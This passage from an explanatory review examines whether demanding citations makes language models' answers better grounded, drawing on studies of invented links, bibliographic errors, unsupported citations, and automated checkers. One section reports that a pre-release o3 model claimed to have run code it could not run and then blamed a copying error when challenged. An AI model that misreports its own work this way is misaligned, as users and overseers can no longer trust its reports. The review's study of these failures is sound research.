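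*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reports a larger removal test, which examined models' written reasoning rather than their citations. Researchers removed one news article at a time from forecasting questions and compared the results with repeat runs on the full set of articles, to allow for random variation. In 460 cases, the removal moved the forecast by more than five percentage points. In 107 of those (23%), the written reasoning did not change beyond random variation, so a reader would not have known from it that the missing article mattered.

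### Whether a prompt can prevent post-rationalisation

No experiment appears to have tested whether prompt wording, such as a requirement to give quotations before the answer, reduces post-rationalisation. Khan and Bhuyan used a single prompt and note that other prompts may give different rates. Two experiments included a relevant instruction, but neither compared the results with those from a prompt without it.

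Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, told Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct never to cite information it had not taken from the supplied document, but it still sometimes cited irrelevant documents. To see why, they copied parts of the model's internal activity between runs with relevant and irrelevant documents. When the question was about the capital of Uganda, the decision to cite depended heavily on whether "Uganda" also appeared in the document. Activity at the answer itself was not among the strongest influences. This may explain why a few matching words can prompt a citation, although the researchers studied one small model and did not trace how it produced the answer.

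In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) required open models to name the legal authority they relied on. In one test, six models judged from the facts of human rights cases whether there had been a violation of Article 8, on private life, or of Article 3, on torture. Swapping the article changed the verdict in 31% to 59% of cases, depending on the model. Some verdicts should have stayed the same, because a court can find violations of both articles or of neither.

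In another test, the researchers replaced the name of a precedent with "Doe v. Roe" and left the surrounding text alone. The models chose a different holding in at most 21.7% of cases. The name evidently had little influence on the choice, but a good lawyer might have reached the same answer from the remaining text.

For prompts that ask for evidence first, it matters whether a model names its evidence before or after it settles on an answer. In the human rights cases, Sadhu and colleagues used the models' internal activity to estimate when each verdict became settled. The models had always named the article before that point, usually by restating the question in the first sentence. Naming the article first therefore did not ensure that the verdict depended on it.

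Quoting a passage before answering may affect the answer more than naming the passage does. Copying an excerpt first changed some of Claude 3 Opus's verdicts, sometimes for the worse, so a prompt could increase the use of a source without improving accuracy. Researchers could test this directly by running the planting experiment twice on the same questions, once with the answer first and once with the quotation first. They could also change a fact in the cited passage and check whether the answer changes.

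Wallat and colleagues suggest letting the model list "model memory" as a source when it has not used a document. A prompt could easily include this option, but the model would have to recognise where its answer came from, and they did not test whether it can.

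## Search tools and research agents

Steven Schwartz wrongly believed that ChatGPT could look up cases. Many commercial models can now search the web, so a request for sources can lead them to real pages. Deep research agents run many searches and combine the results into a long report with links. The model still writes the report, however, and can get the claims or the links wrong.

### Dead and invented links

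*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, April 2026) tested whether such links work. It used answers that ten systems from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had written for *DeepResearch Bench* (2025), a set of 100 research tasks in English and Chinese. Two of the systems were deep research agents and eight were models with a search tool. Newer models have since replaced all ten.

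A program visited each link and, if the page did not load, looked for a copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of past web pages. A dead link counted as stale if the archive had a copy, since the page had once existed, and as invented otherwise. The table shows six of the systems.

| System | Links | Dead, including invented | Invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% |
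| OpenAI Deep Research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| GPT-4.1 with search | 336 | 5.4% | 5.4% |

The ten systems invented between 3% and 13% of their links. Gemini's agent averaged 113 links per report, about 15 of them invented. *DeepResearch Bench* credited the same agent with 111 "effective citations" per report, far more than any other system, although its citation accuracy was well below that of Perplexity's agent.

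Rao and colleagues conclude that deep research agents invent links more often than models with search. Their more informative comparison is within Gemini 2.5 Pro, where the rate rose from 4.8% with ordinary search to 13.3% in the agent. The overall rates (10.7% for agents against 4.8% for models with search) are less informative because Gemini's agent supplied nearly three quarters of the agents' links, and OpenAI's agent had a lower rate than the search models' average. The researchers suggest that OpenAI's agent may cite only addresses it has visited, but they could not inspect either system.

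They also call their rates lower bounds, which is doubtful. The Wayback Machine has not saved every page, so a real page that has disappeared can count as invented. Some live pages also fail to respond to an automated visit. In another test, 65 links failed with a connection error, but 34 of them led to working sites when the researchers reopened them in a full browser. OpenAI's four search models had roughly 110 dead links between them, and none had an archived copy, which is also suspicious. The models may have invented every one, but an address with an added tracking code might also fail to match the archive.

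In a second dataset, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 answered expert-written questions in 32 fields, with a prompt that told them to cite academic or scholarly sources. Of 168,021 links, 8.2% were dead. The rate ranged from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology across fields. Of Claude's links in medicine, 17.4% were dead.

Despite the request for scholarly sources, 18% of GPT-5.1's links led to Reddit. But the researchers took the links from the systems' search records, which apparently include pages that the answers never cited, so the figure measures what GPT-5.1's searches found, not how often it cited Reddit. Every question included the same request, so the experiment can't show whether asking for scholarly sources changed anything.

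### Giving the model a link checker

Rao and colleagues then gave the three models a program called urlhealth, which visits a web address and reports whether the page is live, dead but archived, probably invented, or of unknown status. The models answered 435 of the expert questions and could replace bad links before finishing. Claude and GPT-5.1 could search and check links in the same turn, while Gemini checked its links in a second turn.

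The paper gives two sets of results that do not match. The table shows the percentage of dead links without the checker, with it according to the paper's text, and with it according to the paper's detailed results.

| Model | Without checker | With checker, text | With checker, detailed results |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

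The detailed results count every link a model proposed, perhaps including some that it later removed. By either count, dead links fell at least sixfold in every model. The true share of dead links is probably somewhat higher, because the checker could not classify 10% to 20% of the links. When the researchers opened a sample of unclassified links from the earlier test in a full browser, 11% were dead. At that rate, unclassified links would add one or two percentage points to each model's total.

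Even with access to the checker, GPT-5-nano, a smaller model, gave final answers in which 7.5% of the links still did not work. It called the checker, which flagged certain links as bad, and then proposed the same links again, in some cases over as many as 14 rounds.

The link checker does not test whether a page supports the claim, so replacing an invented link with a live page that does not support it would count as an improvement. The experiment also did not test models that were told to check their links but not given the program, so it does not show how much an instruction alone would have helped.

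### Looking up bibliographic details

A reference can lead to the right paper and still contain errors. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, looked for such errors in BibTeX entries, the structured records that many scientists use to build reference lists. They gave three models with web search (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash) the titles and first authors of 931 papers and asked for each paper's BibTeX entry.

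The models got 83.6% of the details right, but only 50.9% of the entries were entirely correct. The table shows percentage accuracy by field. "Well-known" papers are highly cited ones from 2010 to 2022, and "recent" ones date from 2025 or 2026.

| Field | All papers | Well-known | Recent |
|---|---|---|---|
| First author's surname | 91.1 | 97.3 | 79.8 |
| Type of publication | 91.1 | 99.4 | 72.4 |
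| Year | 88.3 | 98.7 | 67.0 |
| Journal or conference | 87.6 | 97.4 | 67.0 |
| Volume | 83.3 | 89.8 | 57.2 |
| Title | 80.6 | 90.6 | 71.6 |
| Pages | 77.5 | 93.2 | 41.4 |
| DOI | 75.5 | 90.0 | 52.2 |
| Issue number | 72.0 | 74.1 | 59.3 |

The author score is inflated because the prompt already contained the first author's name. Accuracy fell to 79.6% when every author's surname had to match. The prompt also contained the title, and most title errors were small differences in wording or format. Missing details were more common than fabricated ones (10.1% of fields versus 1.8%).

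The models searched for 97.4% of the entries, including nearly all the recent papers, where they did worst. In one entry, Gemini identified a well-known 2012 paper correctly and gave the right number of pages but the wrong range (539–547 instead of 548–556). Rao and Callison-Burch argue that models often find the right paper and then reconstruct its details from memory. This could explain why the models did worse on recent papers than on well-known ones, but new papers may also be harder to find online. The researchers acknowledge that the search records don't show whether a model copied a detail or remembered it.

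They then added clibib, a program that retrieves records from bibliographic databases. In the first version, the model searched for the paper, called clibib and wrote the entry in one process. In the second, the model first wrote an entry using only web search. A separate program then fetched the database record, and the model revised its entry to match. The table shows the percentage of correct details.

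| Model | Web search only | Lookup during writing | Separate lookup and revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81.4 | 86.7 | 92.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.4 | 84.0 | 87.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88.9 | not possible | 94.9 |

With the separate step, the share of entirely correct entries rose from 50.9% to 78.3%. The revision spoiled 0.8% of previously correct details, compared with 4.8% when the lookup took place during writing.

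Rao and Callison-Burch attribute the difference to separating search from revision, but the separate lookup also seems to have used better information. The model had to find the paper's DOI or web address itself in the first version, while the program in the second appears to have taken these identifiers from the benchmark's records. A user who starts with only a title and an author would not have them.

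The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the lookup from that of the instructions, because both versions came with new instructions for using the database record. It had no condition in which a model was told to verify each field without clibib. The size of the improvement still makes the record a more likely cause than the wording, especially for details such as issue numbers, which the model often left out.

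Rao and Callison-Burch also summarise a test by Stefan Szeider (2026) in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to recover 104 computer science references. With web search, 28.2% of its entries were perfect. When software exported the database record directly, 82.7% were perfect. When the model rewrote the record, it left out the DOI, volume and pages 36.5% of the time, even though they were in its input.

### Working links and unsupported claims

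A citation with a working link and correct bibliographic details still may not support the claim. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) audited research reports from 14 models with web search. It checked whether each link opened, whether the page was on the claim's topic, and whether the page supported the specific facts. A language model made the second and third judgements. The table gives the percentage of citations that passed each check for six of the models.

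| Model | Link opens | Page is on topic | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7 | 95.7 | 76.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3 | 92.3 | 58.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2 | 83.9 | 54.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1 | 80.7 | 48.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 93.7 | 47.7 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3 | 87.4 | 38.9 |

All eleven commercial models scored above 94% on the first check and above 80% on the second, but scored between 39% and 77% on the third. Onweller and colleagues call the third score factual accuracy, but it measures whether claims are supported, not whether they are true.

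One system can score so differently because each check requires a closer match than the one before. Suppose a report says that a bridge opened in 1932 and cost £4 million, and cites a page on the bridge's history that gives the date but not the cost. The link opens and the page is on topic, but it doesn't support the claim about the cost. About 46 of every 100 GPT-5.4 citations were to a relevant page that did not support the stated facts. Verma's models had the same problem when they cited the wrong page of the right case.

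The audit's method may have caused some of these failures. When a citation followed several sentences without citations, the audit applied it to all of them, even if it was meant to support only the last. The judge also received only the first 5,000 characters of a page, roughly 800 words, when it assessed relevance. If the same limit applied to the third check, a fact further down the page would have counted as unsupported. People reviewed 50 to 100 of the judge's decisions to calibrate it, but the paper doesn't report how often they agreed. Audits commonly use a model as the judge because paying people to make so many judgements would be too expensive. *DeepTRACE* (2025), another audit of search engines and research agents, needed about 80,000.

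The number of questions is uncertain as well. Onweller and colleagues report 130, but some of their success rates, such as 83.3% and 16.7%, are impossible with 130 questions. All the rates are consistent with 30 questions.

The researchers also varied how many tool calls, such as searches, two of the models could make. When the limit rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported citations fell from 78.6% to 16.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 80.0% to 57.9% for Claude Opus 4.6. The pages stayed on topic throughout. Onweller and colleagues suggest that too much material overwhelms the model. Longer searches may also produce longer reports with more ambitious claims, which would lower the share of supported citations even if the model read each page equally well.

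The exact size of the decline is uncertain. In the main audit, where the commercial models made between 73 and 211 tool calls, GPT-5.4 scored 47.7%. With limits of 70, 100 and 150 calls, it scored between 17% and 37%. Claude's percentages could be based on only a few dozen citations at each limit. Still, both models did best with the fewest calls, which is a reason to doubt that demanding more extensive research will produce better-supported claims.

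### Right answers and wrong evidence

When a user supplies a long document, a model can answer correctly but cite the wrong part of it as evidence. *CiteVQA* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 1,897 questions about 711 PDF documents averaging about 41 pages. The models saw images of the pages and had to answer each question and give the coordinates of a box around the evidence.

An answer passed the strictest test only if it was correct and its evidence was good enough. A judge scored each answer from 0 to 5, and 4 or more counted as correct. The evidence was good enough if the judge gave it at least 4 for how well it supported the answer, or if the boxes covered at least 60% of the passages the question depended on. The table's first column of scores shows the average answer score, rescaled to 100, and the second shows the percentage of questions that passed the strictest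 test.

| Model | Average answer score | Correct answer with good evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.1 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1 | 59.0 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.9 | 17.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 72.3 | 22.5 |

GPT-5.4 had the best answers, but Gemini was much better at locating the evidence. One column is an average score and the other is a pass rate, so subtracting them doesn't give the share of correct answers with wrong evidence. However, the scores do imply a minimum for Qwen3.6-Plus. Its answers averaged 4.3 out of 5, so if the judge gave whole-number scores, at least 65% of them must have scored 4 or 5. Only 17.5% passed the full test, so the model answered at least 47% of the questions correctly without adequate evidence.

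Ma and colleagues report that boxes on the wrong page or around the wrong item caused 35% to 52% of failures, while slightly misplaced boxes caused only 1% to 5%. But some of the boxes in their example from Qwen3-VL-235B contained only blank paper, which looks more like trouble with coordinates than a misunderstanding of the document. *Evidence Attribution in Visual Document Understanding without Coordinates or Region Labels* (2026) has the model quote its evidence instead of giving coordinates, then matches the quotation to a region of the page.

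A model that gives the wrong box may still have used the right passage. Ma and colleagues removed questions that one of the models could answer without seeing any pages, so most correct answers probably depended on the text. If the model used the right passage but failed to say where it was, that would be the reverse of post-rationalisation, because the reader can't find the support the model used.

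### Claims of checking that never took place

A model can also misreport its own work. In April 2025, the research organisation Transluce published *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, about an early version of an OpenAI reasoning model. When a user asked for a large random prime number, the model claimed to have generated and tested one with code, although it had no tool for running code. The number was not prime, and when the user challenged it, the model blamed a copying error. In other conversations, it claimed to have run code on a laptop outside ChatGPT.

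This is the same kind of failure as ChatGPT's assurance to Schwartz that his cases were on Westlaw, except that here the model also invented a procedure to support its claim. Programmers often write "I ran the test and it passed," and a model can write the same sentence without running anything. The problem persisted after o3, since Anthropic's 2026 guide for Claude Fable 5 includes advice on preventing fabricated progress reports.

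A tool log can expose false claims of checking because the software running the model records each call and its result. Suppose a model writes that it opened a drug guideline and confirmed a dose of 100 mg. The log should contain an earlier request for that document and a result that includes that dose. If there is no request, the claim of checking is false. If the request returned an error, the model tried to check but failed. If the result lists 10 mg instead, the model opened the guideline but misreported the dose.

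The logs in the BibTeX experiment show whether a model searched, but not where it got each detail. GPT-5 wrote 49 entries without searching, 48 of them for well-known papers. If it had said it looked those papers up, that would have been false, even though 85.1% of the details were correct. When GPT-5 did search, it retrieved a median of 50 sources per entry, any or none of which could have supplied a given detail. OpenAI's and Google's logs included the search queries and the pages found, while Anthropic's listed the pages but not the queries.

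The log is harder to interpret when an agent divides the work among several models, because the one that writes the report may not have opened any pages itself. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) instructs human annotators to compare each sentence of a report with the agent's plan, its research notes and a list of web addresses that its subagents verified. It warns them that a sentence may draw only on the title of a listed page. A listed address shows that some part of the system checked the page, but the model that wrote the report may never have seen its contents.

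Software can also use the log to prevent errors. Rao and colleagues propose letting a model cite only addresses it has visited. This would stop it from inventing links, whatever the prompt asked for, but it could still misdescribe the pages.

### Separating the wording from the tool

These studies mostly measure what happens when a model's access to information changes. The table shows what each comparison changed.

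| Comparison | What changed | What stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Link checker, Rao and colleagues | A checking tool and the chance to correct links | Models and questions |
| Database lookup, Rao and Callison-Burch | The database record, the instructions and the order of steps | Models and papers |
| Limit on tool calls, Onweller and colleagues | How much the model could search | Models and the demand for citations |
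| Relevant pages only, Ma and colleagues | The documents supplied | Models and questions |

The last comparison gives the clearest evidence that access matters by itself. Replacing a set of documents with only the one that contained the answer raised Qwen3-VL-8B's average answer score from 53.3 to 66.7. Cutting a single document down to the relevant pages produced smaller gains. These gains came from removing irrelevant material, which a search tool often adds.

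The comparison of tool calls has a possible confound. The system prompt required citations in every run, but it also set a minimum amount of searching, which may have changed along with the limit on calls. Miroyan and colleagues' test with hidden citations isolated the effect of search better, whereas Xu and colleagues' comparison also changed the amount of reasoning.

The dental experiment, Zhao and colleagues' reference-list study and Verma's citation checks changed only the prompt's wording and tested models without search. They therefore can't show whether demanding evidence makes a model search more often, choose better pages or read them more carefully.

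Answering that would take four versions of the same test: a plain question and an evidence demand, each with search off and on. If S is the share of claims that a real source supports, then:

Extra effect of the demand when search is available = (S with demand and search − S with search only) − (S with demand only − S with neither)

Suppose the four shares were 60%, 55%, 12% and 10%, in the order of the formula. The demand would add five points with search and two without it, so search would increase the demand's effect by three points. A researcher who compared only the first and last versions would see a rise of 50 points and might credit the prompt with all of it, although search would account for most of it.

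## How to tell cosmetic rigour from grounded rigour

A developer can test whether an evidence demand improves grounding by running a paired trial. The model answers the same questions with and without the demand, using the same documents and tools. Because the developer compares two answers to each question, differences in difficulty between questions can't explain the result.

The trial needs separate scores for form and for each of the five checks. A program can count words, headings, hedging words and citations, and look up whether the sources exist. The developer has to judge support claim by claim. To score truth, the developer needs reference answers written before the trial, or an expert who doesn't know which prompt produced which answer. Use is the hardest to score because it takes extra runs with a planted or altered source, so testing only a sample may be more practical.

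### Comparing the demand with a harmless rewording

Adding words to a prompt may change a model's answer, whatever the words ask for. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek-R1 on 919 medical exam questions. The model changed its answer 14.9% of the time when they swapped the patient's gender, and 14.1% of the time when they left the gender alone and reworded one sentence. Without the second figure, the first could be mistaken for sensitivity to gender.

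Yang and colleagues then repeated an earlier study of how two Llama models triage patients. The earlier study had made four kinds of edit to 100 patient descriptions, such as removing gender or adding expressive language. For each edit, they had another model paraphrase the original description, changing about the same share of the text. After correction for the number of tests, an edit had a significantly larger effect than its paraphrase in only 5 of 120 tests. All five involved expressive language and the smaller model.

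The amount of rewording has to match because more rewording has a larger effect. The smaller model changed its answer to one triage question 6% of the time when paraphrases changed 5% of the text, and 14% of the time when they changed 60%.

Repeated runs of an unchanged prompt cannot replace the paraphrase control. Of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 had effects larger than the model's ordinary variation between such runs, but 12 of those 14 effects were no larger than the effect of a paraphrase. However, a paraphrase that accidentally changes the meaning makes a real effect harder to detect, so Yang and colleagues warn against reading a null result as proof of no effect.

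An evidence demand usually adds a sentence to the prompt, so the control prompt should add one too. In the dental experiment, the extra sentence was "Please cite peer-reviewed dental research." A suitable control would be "Please answer this dental question", which is equally long and asks for nothing new. The control shouldn't contain words like "carefully" or "accurately", because these also ask for rigour.

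The wording of the demand also needs to vary, or the trial will test only one sentence. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, gave nine models the same word limit, worded in four ways. The models followed "Answer using exactly N words" 54.9% of the time. They followed a longer version 48.2% of the time, one that put the number at the end 36.7% of the time, and "Avoid using any number of words other than N" 33.8% of the time. A word limit is much simpler than a demand for evidence, so the wording of an evidence demand could easily matter as much.

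### Why one run of one question is not enough

Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent*, asked GPT-4o each question in a graduate-level science test 100 times per prompt. Beginning the prompt with "Please" instead of "I order you to" raised accuracy on some questions and lowered it on others, by up to 60 percentage points, but the differences evened out over the whole test.

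With 100 runs per prompt, chance alone would typically move the difference on a single question by no more than about 7 points. The largest differences were probably real effects on those questions, but they are not evidence about politeness in general. Similarly, a user who tries an evidence demand on one question could get a large, repeatable improvement and still learn little about whether it would help on other questions.

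### One trial worked through

Suppose a developer gives 100 questions to a model with a search tool, running each question five times under each of three prompts: the plain question, the question with a neutral sentence, and the question with a demand for evidence. Each claim carries at most one citation. The table gives invented results per 100 questions, averaged over the five runs.

| Count | Plain question | Neutral sentence | Evidence demand |
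|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 100 | 100 | 80 |
| Words per answer | 180 | 185 | 380 |
| Claims | 580 | 600 | 960 |
| Citations | 190 | 200 | 720 |
| Citations to real sources | 182 | 190 | 648 |
| Citations that support their claim | 145 | 150 | 432 |
| False claims | 59 | 60 | 96 |

The neutral sentence changed little, so the wording of the demand probably caused the larger changes in the last column. The next table compares the demand with the neutral sentence on four measures. The second and third are citation recall and citation precision.

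| Measure | Neutral sentence | Evidence demand |
|---|---|---|
| Supported claims per answer | 150 ÷ 100 = 1.5 | 432 ÷ 80 = 5.4 |
| Share of claims supported | 150 ÷ 600 = 25% | 432 ÷ 960 = 45% |
| Share of citations that support their claim | 150 ÷ 200 = 75% | 432 ÷ 720 = 60% |
| Errors per question | 60 ÷ 100 = 0.60 | 96 ÷ 100 = 0.96 |

The demand looks like a success on the first two measures and a failure on the last two. All four are correct, but they matter to different readers. Readers who open every source have more material to use, but those who treat a citation as a guarantee are worse off, because 40% of the citations now fail to support their claim, up from 25%.

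Although the share of supported claims rose, the number of unsupported claims also rose, from 450 to 528. And some of the supported claims may be padding. An answer about a migraine drug can cite a textbook for the statement that migraine is a type of headache, which is true and well supported but doesn't help someone choose a drug. Suppose the developer marks which claims are needed to answer the question, and finds 90 supported ones with the neutral sentence and 120 with the demand. The number of needed claims with support then rose by a third, while the total number of supported claims nearly tripled.

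The abstentions can hide a change in accuracy. Overall, 10% of claims were false with both prompts (60 of 600 with the neutral prompt and 96 of 960 with the demand). But suppose the demand led the model to decline the same 20 hard questions in every run, and that the neutral prompt had produced 120 claims on those questions, 30 of them false. On the other 80 questions, 30 of the neutral prompt's 480 claims would be false, or about 6%, compared with 10% of the demand's 960. The demand would then have made the model less accurate on the questions it answered.

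Errors per question can mislead in the opposite direction, because a model that declines every question makes no errors. The developer should therefore also report supported claims per question, counting each abstention as zero. In this trial, that figure is 1.5 with the neutral sentence and 4.32 with the demand.

### Resampling by question

The trial produced 500 responses per prompt, but to only 100 questions. Five responses to a hard question tend to go wrong in similar ways, so they carry less information than responses to five different questions. Neither the dental experiment nor the study of trust in citations accounted for this overlap.

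A bootstrap can estimate the uncertainty without that mistake. It draws 100 questions at random from the original 100, so some come up more than once and others not at all. For each question drawn, it takes all the responses under every prompt, then recalculates the difference between prompts. It repeats this at least a thousand times, and the middle 95% of the differences form the confidence interval. Yang and colleagues used 1,000 draws for some of their measures and kept each original prompt together with its edited versions.

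For an average difference, a formula shows how much the choice matters. If B is the standard deviation of the true differences between questions, W is the standard deviation between runs of the same question, r is the number of runs and n is the number of questions:

Standard error = √((B² + W²/r) ÷ n)

In the invented trial, the demand added 0.36 errors per question. If B is 2 and W is 1.5, the standard error is √((4 + 0.45) ÷ 100) = 0.21, and the 95% interval runs from about −0.05 to 0.77. Treating all 500 responses as independent would make this uncertain result look significant, because the standard error would fall to √((4 + 2.25) ÷ 500) = 0.11 and the interval, 0.14 to 0.58, would exclude zero.

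Most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of questions, so the interval would include zero even with unlimited runs. With 400 questions and five runs, it would be 0.15 to 0.57.

### Splitting an answer into claims

To count supported claims, the developer first has to split each answer into statements that can be true or false on their own. Take an invented sentence with a citation at the end: "A 2014 trial of 312 adults found that the drug halved migraine days, so doctors now prescribe it first." It makes at least five claims:

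1. There was a trial of the drug in 2014.
2. It enrolled 312 adults.
3. It found that the drug halved migraine days.
4. Doctors now prescribe the drug first.
5. They do so because of the trial.

If the cited paper reports the trial, it can support the first three claims but not the last two, which concern what happened afterwards. A grader who scored the sentence as one claim would have to call it unsupported or overlook the gap, while one who split it into five claims would score it as 60% supported. Because finer splitting can change the score even when the answer is the same, the same person or program should split the answers from every prompt, using rules written in advance.

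Each claim has to make sense when read alone and keep its qualifiers. A drug referred to as "it" has to be named, and if the answer says that the drug worked in mice, dropping "in mice" makes the claim stronger than the one the model made. Ideally, whoever splits the answer into claims works from a copy without citations and doesn't know which prompt produced the answer.

A checker then compares each claim with the passage cited for it and records whether the passage fully supports, partly supports, doesn't support or contradicts the claim. A page that won't open needs a separate label, because the failure may be temporary. Checking whether the claim is true is a separate step that requires another source.

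### How often automated checkers are wrong

When a language model does the checking, its mistakes can shrink or distort the difference between prompts. Suppose the checker flags a share D of the citations that don't support their claim and a share F of those that do. If b is the true share of bad citations, the share it flags is:

q = D × b + F × (1 − b)

Solving for b gives:

b = (q − F) ÷ (D − F)

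In Verma's experiment with the stricter prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 flagged 51.5% of wrong pages in court opinions and 5.1% of sound citations. At those rates, in the invented trial, it would flag about 17% of citations from the neutral prompt and 24% of those from the evidence demand. The share of citations that seemed sound would fall from 83% to 76%, while the true share fell from 75% to 60%. The formula recovers the true figures only if D and F are right for these answers.

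Error rates measured on one set of citations may not apply to another. *CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested how well eight systems check whether references exist and have the right details. One test set contained 3,586 real references and 2,500 fakes, mostly made by altering real ones. The other contained references collected from papers and preprints, of which 2,889 were correct and 467 were fake or had serious errors. The table shows four of the systems. F1 combines the share of fakes a system catches with the share of its flags that are right. A perfect score is 1.

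| System | Fakes caught, generated / real-world | Correct references flagged, generated / real-world | F1, generated / real-world |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 91% / 78% | 0% / 48% | 0.955 / 0.331 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99% / 75% | 94% / 26% | 0.594 / 0.444 |
| GPTZero | 72% / 72% | 17% / 47% | 0.734 / 0.313 |
| CiteAudit | 97% / 95% | 4% / 5% | 0.959 / 0.838 |

GPT-5.2 flagged none of the correct references in the generated set but 1,379 of the 2,889 in the real-world set. Part of its drop in F1 comes from the real-world set's smaller proportion of fakes, which makes false alarms a larger share of the flags. If the real-world set had contained the same proportion of fakes as the generated set, the model's F1 would have been about 0.63, still far below 0.955.

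Shi and colleagues argue that their generated fake references resemble real-world fakes because GPTZero, a commercial detector, caught 72% of each. But GPTZero's false alarms on correct references nearly tripled between the two sets, so the correct references were evidently less alike. Shi and colleagues describe real-world references as noisier and less complete. They also found that telling the web versions of commercial models to search did not reliably lead to a search that users could verify.

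Their own system performed much better, but its flags still need checking. In a list of 100 references with 5 fakes, it would catch nearly all the fakes but also flag about 5 correct references.

*Source or It Didn't Happen* (Li, Lin and Ma, 2026) describes CiteTracer, a newer checker with a third verdict for references it can't settle, such as one that uses an author's nickname. CiteTracer caught 97.1% of 957 fabricated references from papers that two conferences had rejected. But that set contained no correct references, so a program that flagged everything would have scored 100%. CiteTracer also did well on a generated set that included correct references, though GPT-5.2's results show that low false alarm rates on generated sets may not hold on other references.

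All these systems check whether a cited source exists and whether its bibliographic details are correct, but none of these tests measures whether the source supports the claim. For either kind of checker, the safest course is to check a random sample of citations from each prompt by hand and estimate D and F separately for each prompt. The demand for evidence changes which citations appear as well as how many, so the checker may make different mistakes on each group.

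### Cheap screens for invented references

Checking whether several models give the same title can help identify doubtful references without a database search. Naser found that when only one of ten models gave a title, it matched a real paper 16.5% of the time. The rate was 87.4% for titles that two models gave and 95.6% for titles that three or more gave. A later breakdown in the paper lists 91.8% for three models and 97% for five or more, so the 95.6% figure slightly overstates the rate for exactly three.

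Repetition by one model works in a similar way. Naser ran each prompt three times. Of the references that appeared in only one run, 28.6% were real, compared with 88.9% of those that appeared in two or more. Naser attributes this to a model's tendency to recall a real paper in the same form each time, whereas the details of an invented one vary. The check depends on some randomness in the model's choice of words. If the developer sets the model to always choose the most likely word, it should repeat its inventions too.

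Both screens favour famous papers. A correct reference to an obscure paper may appear only once, and they would then discard it. Models from the same company are also not independent of each other. Of all the titles that either GPT-5-mini or GPT-5-nano gave, 54% came from both, compared with 15% to 25% for most pairs of models.

The figures may also be too high, because Naser's totals probably include a task in which models picked papers from a supplied list. In that task, several models could agree on a real paper because its title was on the list, which would make agreement look more informative than it is for references from memory.

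Naser also trained a classifier to detect invented references from their text alone, using 27 features such as the number of authors and the length of the journal's name. Its AUC was 0.876, meaning it would rank a random invented reference as more likely to be fake than a random real one about 88% of the time. On references from models left out of its training data, its AUC averaged 0.834, ranging from 0.672 for Kimi K2.5 to 0.916 for GPT-4o-mini.

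The classifier is poorly suited to comparing prompts because it relies on surface form. In Naser's data, 22% of verified references contained "et al.", compared with 5% of hallucinated ones, and the verified ones were older on average. A prompt that asks for full author lists or recent papers would change these features, so the classifier's scores could rise or fall even if the share of real references stayed the same.

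At best, these screens show which references probably exist, not whether they support the claims they accompany.

### Benchmarks that reward visible evidence

Some benchmarks give credit for evidence in the answer without checking it against a source. *SciIF* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets 334 university-level science problems and requires answers to follow rules such as stating assumptions, checking units or giving the range in which a formula applies. An answer must contain every piece of evidence a rule requires in strict mode, but only the main pieces in loose mode. In both modes, graders must not fill in missing steps, even when the final answer is right.

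On problems with several rules, the best model followed all of them only 29.6% of the time, although strong models got more than 80% of answers right. A model may have used the right units throughout and failed only because it never wrote out a check, so these figures don't show that most of the correct answers rested on bad reasoning. Loose mode was meant to separate such omissions from real violations, but Su and colleagues report no loose-mode scores for SciIF.

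SciIF requires evidence to refer to the symbols and values in the problem, and graders must verify any check that the model claims to have made. Making the rules more explicit also made the graders more consistent. GPT-5.1 went from passing 68.7% of answers to 79.1%, while Gemini 3 Flash went from 88.0% to 81.4%.

The risk is greater when the same scores become a training target. Su and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with this reward:

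Reward = 0.7 × rules followed + 0.3 × answer correct

The reward gives 0.7 to a wrong answer with all the required statements and 0.3 to a correct answer with none of them. In the appendix, training with this reward raised the model's compliance with the rule on symbols and constants from 5.9% to 24.5%, but raised accuracy only from 24.3% to 25.7%. Final accuracy is higher in the main results, at 31.7%, but most of that gain came from an earlier stage of training on worked solutions. The reward mainly taught the model to write the evidence down, which helps readers check the work but does little to make it correct.

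*Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (Purpura, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a weaker standard of evidence. Its benchmark has models write texts such as marketing emails under up to 20 rules. One rule is to support every claim with a reason or evidence "within the text". The paper's example replaces "It's faster" with "It's faster because it uses a next-generation processor." GPT-4o-mini graded compliance with this rule, and the seven models passed between 78% and 93% of the time.

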